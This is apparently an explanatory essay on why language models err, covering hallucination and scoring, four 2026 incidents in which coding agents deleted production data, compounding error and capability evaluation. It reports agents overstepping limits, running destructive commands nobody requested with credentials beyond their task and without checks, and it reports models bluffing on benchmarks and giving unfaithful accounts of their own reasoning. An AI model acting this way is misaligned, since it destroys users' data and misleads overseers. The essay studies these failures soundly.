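A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but training a base model to predict text does little to encourage that answer. Writers who mention a birthday usually know the date, so a model that often wrote "I don't know" instead of a date would predict the text badly, and δ would be large.

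The training objective therefore explains why a base model guesses, though Kalai and colleagues stress that the proof covers any method of fitting the distribution of text, not only next-word prediction. The data determines how much the model has to guess. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) separates arbitrary facts, such as the year *The Shining* was published, from systematic ones that follow from rules. A model can work out 17 × 23 without having seen the answer, but neither a model nor a person can work out a stranger's birthday.

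Network design accounts for other errors. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. A model may receive this word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

What the theory counts as an error is somewhat disputed. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework behind the theory defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it had made a real discovery. The 2025 version avoids this problem by defining errors as falsehoods, and the two definitions hardly differ for birthdays.

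Post-training can remove the guaranteed minimum error rate, because a deployed model doesn't have to stay calibrated to the text. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. They attribute deployed models' habit of presenting guesses as facts to the way models are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave credit only for right answers, so "I don't know" scored zero. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting a date right, guessing earns an average of 0.6 points on such a test and admitting doubt earns none, so developers who train for high scores will train the model to guess.

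"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how sure it needs to be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 60 per cent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so it should say that it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the latest models still hallucinated. The minimum error rate for base models will remain as long as people write about arbitrary facts, but it doesn't determine how often a deployed model of 2026 must err. Web search helps with facts such as birthdays, but when a search finds nothing, guessing can still raise a model's score if wrong answers lose no points. To that extent, bluffing results from how developers score models, not from next-token prediction.

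### Back pain and old habits

People also have traits that reflect how they evolved. McCoy and colleagues mention lower back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a change of task, since we walk upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. Our taste for fatty food was useful when such food was scarce, but our environment has changed. The blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, is a quirk of design.

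Human mistakes also follow frequency and habit. In January people write last year's date, and a tired proofreader could easily read "chanted" as "changed". Students bluff when they don't know an exam answer, for the same reason that language models guess on benchmarks.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than the models they tested, because people can apply an abstract method to any example. They did not test people on the same ciphers, so this remains a guess, but research on riddles offers some support. One riddle is how a driver could see a cow on an unlit road with no moon and the headlights off, and the answer is that it was daytime. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that even children between three and seven gradually learn to tell questions that need such an inventive answer from questions they can take literally.

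A trace is good evidence of where a system came from, but it doesn't show what the system can do now. People walk on two legs even though their back pain is a sign that their ancestors walked on four. In the cipher tests, GPT-4 decoded about one in eight messages like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", and o1 decoded nearly half of the least likely ones. A system that only produced likely sentences would almost never come up with these, so both models must have been doing some actual decoding, though their preference for likely text made it less reliable.

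McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode a cipher at all, but they still recommend viewing a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". This view is useful for finding errors, since it led them to some that tests designed for people would have missed. But it leaves out a lot as a description of what the system is.

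## What goes wrong when language models act as agents?

When a model decodes a cipher wrongly, the reader can ignore the answer, but an agent's mistake can change a computer before anyone has read its output. In 2026, several agents destroyed data that their users needed, and four of these accidents left enough evidence to reconstruct them step by step.

In the formula s′ = f(s, a), an agent can cause an accident by being wrong about s, the current state, or f, what the action will do. It may also fail to check something it could easily have checked. And it may have access its task doesn't require, which lets an ordinary mistake do far more damage. Most real accidents combine several of these problems.

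### A company loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which those companies depended on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The steps below come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

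1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it met a login credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains.
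4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which it identified by a long code.
5. Railway deleted the volume at once. It held the production data.

The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic supplied the model, but another company made Cursor.

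Crane and Railway disagree about some details. Crane wrote that Railway's customers could not limit what a token does, and that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but this one had the widest access possible. Railway admits that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Railway kept separate backups off site and later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane posted before the recovery, which explains most of the difference between the two accounts of the backups.

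Both sides agree that the agent had no way to undo its request. Customers had 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion through the API was immediate. (Railway has since added the same delay to the API.) The agent could have learned this from the API's documentation, which a Railway employee quotes in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's loss eleven days earlier: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

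The excessive access is the clearest failure here, because a token for managing web domains should not be able to delete a database. The agent also didn't check which environment the volume belonged to. It probably mistook the volume for a staging one, but the main evidence for that is what it wrote afterwards.

Abdelwahab explains the deletion by saying that a next-word predictor "is going to do what a next word predictor does". The same post also gives a better explanation, that agents often have a wrong model of the difference between production and staging. That error would explain the deletion just as well if the agent were not a word predictor.

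### A live database in a disposable role

The July accident happened to a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to the 28th. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) described it on the Russian news site SecurityLab on 30 July, so the early August date in one of the reports the database lists can't be right.

The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the structure of the tables. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma keeps these changes, called migrations, in a folder and works out the resulting structure by replaying them all in a spare database, the shadow database. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) explains that the tool wipes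 the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it is supposed to be disposable.

The agent ran the "migrate diff" command and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma wiped the live database and started rebuilding it from the migrations folder, which was out of date. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users, its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. Replaying old migrations would have exactly this effect, which supports the account. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

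According to Antipov, the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. That may be right, but the agent may instead have known that the database was live and not known that "migrate diff" would wipe it. Programmers normally use "diff" for a comparison, which doesn't usually destroy the things being compared. We can't tell from the command whether the agent was wrong about s, as Antipov says, or about f. Prisma's documentation does warn that using the main database as the shadow "might delete all the data in your database", so a check would have prevented the accident in either case.

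Madden argues that the tool, not the agent, is at fault in accidents like this, and recommends a new version of Prisma that needs no shadow database. That change would have saved the data, but it would not have made the agent's beliefs about the database or the command more accurate.

### A safeguard tested on real files

The third accident happened while an agent was trying to make deletion safer. Guillemot (2026) describes it from the developer's side in *Bad news*, a thread posted on 26 August.

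1. Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a system that would give each agent its own part of /tmp/, the folder for temporary files, and clear it later.
2. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running. When Guillemot called it overcomplicated, Fable started a critical review of its own design, which Guillemot had not requested.
3. The review set off Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the software switched from Fable to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.
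4. Opus 4.8 pointed out that /tmp/ might contain symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere, and that deleting through a link could destroy data outside the folder.
5. It therefore wrote a script that was supposed to refuse to delete anything outside /tmp/. To prove that this worked, it told the script to delete the home directory, where a user's own files are.
6. The script deleted the home directory.

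Guillemot had wanted to delete the contents of /tmp/, but they survived. The thread's opening post attributes the deletion to Fable, although the thread also says that Opus 4.8 was running at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, but nobody ran the same test on Fable. The losses were smaller than the opening post implies, because many of the files were on GitHub, a site for storing code, and another agent pieced together fragments of others from the disk.

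This agent seems to have known the state well enough. It chose the home directory because the script should never delete it. Its mistake was about f, because it expected the script it had just written to reject that path. Such expectations are often wrong, which is why people test new code and why a test should do no harm when the code fails. The agent could have tested the script on an empty folder created outside /tmp/. It had just considered the fairly subtle danger of symbolic links, but it missed the much simpler danger that a failed test could delete the home directory.

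OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a handful of related cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model tried to change HOME, the variable that stores the address of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had also turned off the sandbox, which limits the files an agent can reach. Guillemot's loss may have had a similar cause, since the headline in Tom's Hardware attributes it to a "variable collision", but Guillemot's thread doesn't include the script.

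### Through 614 links

The September accident is the least well confirmed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that the developer's original Reddit post has disappeared. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) says that nobody has independently verified the scale of the loss.

The developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make a series of repairs to his software for analysing old stock-option prices. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

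An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote one that would delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script followed them and deleted what it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the mirror, and Craig concluded that the other 48,218 were live.

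The script also reached the folder where Git, a program for tracking versions of code, kept the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. Craig had no up-to-date copy anywhere else.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent failed to recognise the junctions as links. That is a reasonable inference, but the agent may instead have identified the junctions and wrongly predicted that its script would leave their targets alone. Some ways of deleting a folder remove only the junction, while others follow it and delete the files it points to. A dry run, in which the script lists the files it would delete without deleting them, would have exposed the problem either way, because the list would have been more than seven times as long as it should have been.

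### Sorting the failures

| Accident | State | Outcome | Check it could have made | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Probably took a production volume for a staging one | Expected deletion to fix a login problem | Which environment used the volume | A token with power over the whole account |
| Live database, July | Perhaps took the live database for a spare | Or didn't foresee that the command would wipe it | Prisma's documentation | Could change the live database |
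| Home directory, August | Knew what it was deleting | Wrongly expected its script to refuse | A test on an empty folder | Could delete all the user's files |
| Linked folders, September | Perhaps missed the junctions | Or didn't foresee that the script would follow them | A dry run | Could delete the live project |

The last two columns are much more certain than the first two. Documentation and permissions leave records, so anyone can check what an agent could have looked up and what it was able to delete. We have to infer what it thought the state was, or what it expected a command to do, from its reasoning before the act or from experiments on the model. One such experiment would be to show the model a list of the mirror's contents, with the junctions marked, and ask what the script would do.

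The access column explains the size of each loss, but not why the agent made the mistake. In a proper sandbox, Craig's agent would have been no better at predicting outcomes and would have written the same script. The script would have stopped with an error at the first junction, and the mistake would have gone unreported.

Users of other companies' agents have reported similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on a Google forum, a user says that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro emptied a database while trying to reset a password. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says that OpenAI's Codex, when asked to delete unnecessary files from one project, deleted 700 gigabytes from across the drive. Nobody has verified either report, and such reports can be wrong about the cause. At least one developer blamed an agent for lost work but later traced the loss to a bug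 in a home-made tool.

We can't work out from these stories how often agents destroy data, because nobody publishes the number of times they could have and didn't. Ten disasters in a week would be one per hundred million commands if agents ran a billion commands that week, or one per ten thousand if they ran 100,000. The news would look the same in both cases. It also covers dramatic accidents but not the times an agent stops to ask which database it is connected to.

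### What an apology is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without verifying this or reading Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as testimony. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* is more careful and advises readers to be skeptical of details from the chatbot.

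Parts of the confession can be checked against the session record, such as whether anyone asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened the documentation. Even in these parts, the confession slightly overstates the agent's fault. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive git commands, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the deletion went against the rule's purpose but not its wording.

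The agent's claim about what it had assumed is much weaker evidence. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Its input now includes the deletion, the damage and an angry user's question, and post-training has made a frank apology a likely response. It might well generate the same apology if the real cause was a wrong belief about the volume, an unlucky draw during sampling, or a habit of removing obstacles that reinforcement learning had rewarded.

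Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent acted because it believed the volume was for staging. If it would write "I guessed" 90 per cent of the time when that belief was the cause, and 80 per cent of the time when something else was, then reading those words should raise our estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

The apology could still contain some information about the real cause, because attention gives the network access to what it computed for earlier tokens. But training seldom rewards a model for describing its own computations correctly, and researchers have found large differences between models' explanations and the actual causes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it had used a different method. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers added hints about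 the answers to test questions. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but the result shows that even reasoning written before an answer can leave out what determined it.

One could test a confession by giving the record of the session to a different model, telling it that it was the agent, and asking why it deleted the volume. If that model wrote much the same confession, the original probably contained only what an outsider could have inferred from the record.

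The July and September agents reported their mistakes before anyone accused them. The July agent interrupted its routine reports to say it had to stop and check for damage, then said it had destroyed the database. The September agent told Craig to stop and read because it had broken something. These messages are no better evidence of the cause, but they show that both agents could recognise a disaster from its results. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making things worse, whereas these two stopped, but only after the data was gone.

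### Small errors over many steps

LeCun has a general argument for expecting long tasks to go wrong. If a system has a probability e of making a mistake at each step, the mistakes are independent and none can be repaired, then its chance of completing n steps correctly is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. LeCun made this argument about tokens, to show that a language model's answers must drift from the truth as they get longer, but it applies equally well to an agent's commands.

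The usual reply is that agents correct themselves. If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1 per cent of its steps remain wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an unrepaired error is about 90 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). An agent that mistypes a file name, for example, gets an error message and can try again. The loop exists largely to allow such corrections.

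This reply holds only if the agent can notice and repair its errors. In all four accidents the destructive command ran successfully, so there was no error message to react to. The September agent noticed its mistake only after the script had finished. Even if an agent repairs all its other errors, one that averages one irreversible error per 10,000 steps has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without one, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000.

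In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they can't carry out a plan reliably, so they provided the plan. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn it received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. This needs no insight, and all but the smallest models did the first step perfectly. But accuracy fell as the task went on, though larger models stayed accurate for longer.

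Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. The researchers edited the history of a task to include more or fewer wrong totals, then measured the model's accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Making the models larger did not solve this.

This is what one would expect of a text predictor. In ordinary documents, a wrong sum is more likely to follow a page of wrong sums than a page of right ones, so a model trained to continue documents should make more errors when its context already contains them. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that next-token prediction affects how agents fail. It also makes LeCun's formula too optimistic for the affected models, since their errors are not independent.

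However, the effect largely disappeared in models that reasoned before answering. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer whatever came before. The software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may also have helped. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one turn. GPT-5, the best in the study, managed more than 1,000.

Sinha and colleagues also point out an encouraging consequence of LeCun's formula. A system with an error rate of e per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln 0.5/ln(1 − e) steps, which is 69 steps when e is 1 per cent and 693 when e is 0.1 per cent. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

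### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to agents. They fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time the tasks took people. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent. An agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the agent takes.

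Between 2019 and early 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, reaching roughly an hour. In February 2026 METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident, was about 14.5 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since.

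If every step of a task carried the same small risk of error and no error could be repaired, that error rate would be enough to predict how often an agent succeeds at tasks of any length. The task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, since ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32. Kwa and colleagues found that it was closer to a fifth. Agents therefore fail at some short tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict, probably because tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

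The researchers also read and classified some of the failed attempts. Both models, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the early reasoning model o1, are old.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistake in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
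| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The sample is small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But if the reply to LeCun is right, we should expect the fall in the top row. GPT-4 often got stuck repeating itself, while o1 usually tried something different when an action failed. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too soon, which includes handing in work without checking it properly. All four of the 2026 accidents also involved a missing check, though the models were much more capable.

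A long time horizon doesn't mean that an agent is safe to leave alone with a database. In METR's tests, an agent that runs out of ideas gets the same failing score as one that deletes everything. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they run on computers where nothing of value can be lost. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and real work is often messier still. PocketOS had live data, a forgotten token and a misleading permission system, none of which was part of the agent's task.

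### Erratic and systematic failure

An agent that deletes the wrong volume might do so every time it meets the same situation, or once in a thousand times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*, using a standard way of splitting up error:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is 10, so all its error comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

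Researchers gave models the same problems repeatedly, including science questions, coding tasks and tests of safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance, meaning differences between its attempts at the same problem. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more consistent than smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

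A model can be highly incoherent and still make few errors. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.04. The large model is far more accurate, but its incoherence is 67 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the small model, because squared bias falls proportionally more than variance between the two.

Each of the four accidents happened once, so we don't know whether it was systematic or mostly bad luck. To find out, someone would have to restore the files and the conversation to just before the mistake and run the agent from there a hundred times. If Opus 4.8 tried to delete the home directory in 95 of the runs, it would have a systematic fault in how it designs tests, whereas if it did so in two, the accident would be mostly bad luck, though that rate would still be far too high. The deletions that Sottiaux investigated look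 at least partly systematic, since the same confusion over HOME recurred for different users.

Before running a destructive command, the software could ask the model for five independent proposals and stop if they disagreed. This would catch many erratic mistakes, because a rare bad choice is unlikely to come up five times in a row, but it would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

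## Does a mistake show that intelligence is missing?

Suppose an agent tried to delete the home directory in 95 runs out of a hundred. To conclude that it isn't intelligent, we would have to infer that it lacks some ability, such as foreseeing what a test will do if the code fails, and that nothing without this ability can be intelligent. People who cite a striking error often make both inferences at once. But plenty of intelligent people can't read a map, so one missing ability tells us little about whether an agent is intelligent. And an error may not show that the ability is missing, as psychologists knew long before language models.

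### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) gives the example that someone who has spoken English from birth may still say "I swimmed yesterday". That speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped, perhaps through inattention. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned the language lacks the knowledge itself.

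Psychologists who study infants and animals have to distinguish slips from ignorance without being able to ask their subjects. Babies drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, which can make them seem ignorant of gravity. In puppet shows, though, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

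Research on a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky had the opposite result. Researchers had human parents raise Nim, and because chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, they taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, this failure was much better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

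Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe obstacles of this kind for language models. A test may require more than the ability it is meant to measure. In one experiment, researchers asked models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The researchers also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, and the models often did better this way. They could distinguish the sentences but had trouble answering a question about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a similar case, in which a base model can't answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format but may still give the right answer a higher probability.

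A model may also make a mistake because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights, it preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

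The most direct evidence comes from small networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers found that a network could already contain a general method for these sums and still get new ones wrong, because memorised answers interfered with the method until further training removed them.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because a failure can have many causes. It recommends looking for groups of similar questions that a model keeps failing.

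### What does it mean for a model to try?

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single answer proves little, because he could be right by luck or wrong because the light was poor. Even a perfect score proves little if he has memorised the answers for these vases.

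For Harding and Sharadin, a model "tries" to do a task if its output is best explained as directed at that task, which doesn't require a will. One test is to edit the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when we change 23 to 24, and stay the same when we replace the plus sign with the word "plus". But if the prompt had told it to output 57 whatever the question, changing 23 to 24 would make no difference, and its correct answer would not be evidence that it can add. A model can also try to add and fail. If its totals were always one too low, they would still depend on the numbers and the operation in the question.

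Under their full definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings, so failure with one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

This may seem too forgiving, because someone could excuse any failure by saying that the model wasn't trying or that a better prompt must exist. Harding and Sharadin limit the first excuse by having evaluators decide in advance how to test whether a model is trying. They also distrust conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. The second excuse is harder to limit because nobody can test every prompt, so it is easier to prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one.

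The definition also separates what an agent can do from what it does without being asked. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't check which environment the volume belonged to, so the accident is little evidence about whether it could have found out. Even if the agent had that ability, it didn't protect PocketOS, because the agent didn't use it.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

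In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used errors to argue for a general limit on reasoning models. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

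Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

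Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing.) The reply has three main objections:

- The lists of moves become enormous, and a model may cut its answer short. One model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
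- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had given models such puzzles and scored them as failures.
- When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they were highly accurate. Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical test.

The objection about River Crossing is simply right, and Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The objection about length is weaker. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move:

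| Discs | Fewest moves | Tokens needed | Typical first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Hardly any |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Before move 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Over the limit |

The figures for 5 and 12 discs are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lawsen admits that most models collapsed before nine discs, well within the limit, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, an evaluator should discard an answer that breaks off with a remark about length, because it isn't an attempt at the full list, but an answer with an illegal move at step 40 counts as a failed attempt.

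Lawsen also defends the models with a point LeCun made, that tiny error rates add up over a long answer, but this doesn't fit the results very well. If the error rate were steady, a first mistake around move 40 would imply a rate of about 2.5 per cent per move, and a model with that rate would complete the 31 moves for five discs less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it did slightly worse.

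The two sides interpret the programs differently. Shojaee and colleagues compare using one to answering a calculus exam with software when the teacher is testing whether the student understands integration. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is a fair reason not to count the programs as evidence of reasoning. But a model that can write the program has the method in some form, so its trouble seems to be carrying out the method by hand. This would also explain why putting the method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less familiar, so the trouble isn't limited to the Tower of Hanoi.

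The failure on River Crossing with three pairs is the hardest to excuse. The puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule by about the fifth, so the failure can't be explained by a long solution or an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle. That fits what McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, where models did better on familiar tasks.

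The experiments show that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long or unfamiliar plans in text. They compared models with each other rather than with people, few of whom could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. The limit on length has since risen. When Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5, it carried out more than 1,000 steps of a simpler task in one turn.

### Errors that no person would make

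A pattern of errors makes a better argument against intelligence in language models than any single error does. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail at problems for schoolchildren. One of her examples comes from another Apple study, in which models did much worse when problems contained irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count.

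Among people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, so we expect a good mathematician to be able to count kiwis. If a system can do advanced mathematics but can't count kiwis, it probably does the mathematics differently from a mathematician. Mitchell concludes that whatever world models these systems have "are not like ours", but not that the systems lack intelligence. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she adopts the common description of AI as an alien kind of intelligence.

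Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make a related argument about agents. We normally assume that an agent stays the same agent from one moment to the next, with fairly stable goals. Perrier and Bennett doubt that this holds for agents built on language models, for four reasons:

- The network keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so someone has to put them back into its input.
- It may answer the same question differently each time.
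- A small change in wording can change what it does.
- It deals with the world only through tokens that describe it, and these descriptions can leave things out.

These weaknesses are good reasons not to trust an agent the way we trust a colleague, but weaker reasons to deny that it is intelligent. People with severe amnesia can't form new memories, but they can still reason. People also choose differently depending on whether a doctor says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die. Still, few people have all these weaknesses at once, and Perrier and Bennett are right that an agent's fluent messages hide them.

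### Judging people by the same standard

Critics say such comparisons often flatter people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. He was writing about image-recognition and game-playing networks, whose critics said they needed large amounts of data, were opaque and tended to exploit loopholes in their rewards. He argues that human decisions are also opaque, that people exploit loopholes too, and that they learn from more examples than most people assume.

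The tests can also be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

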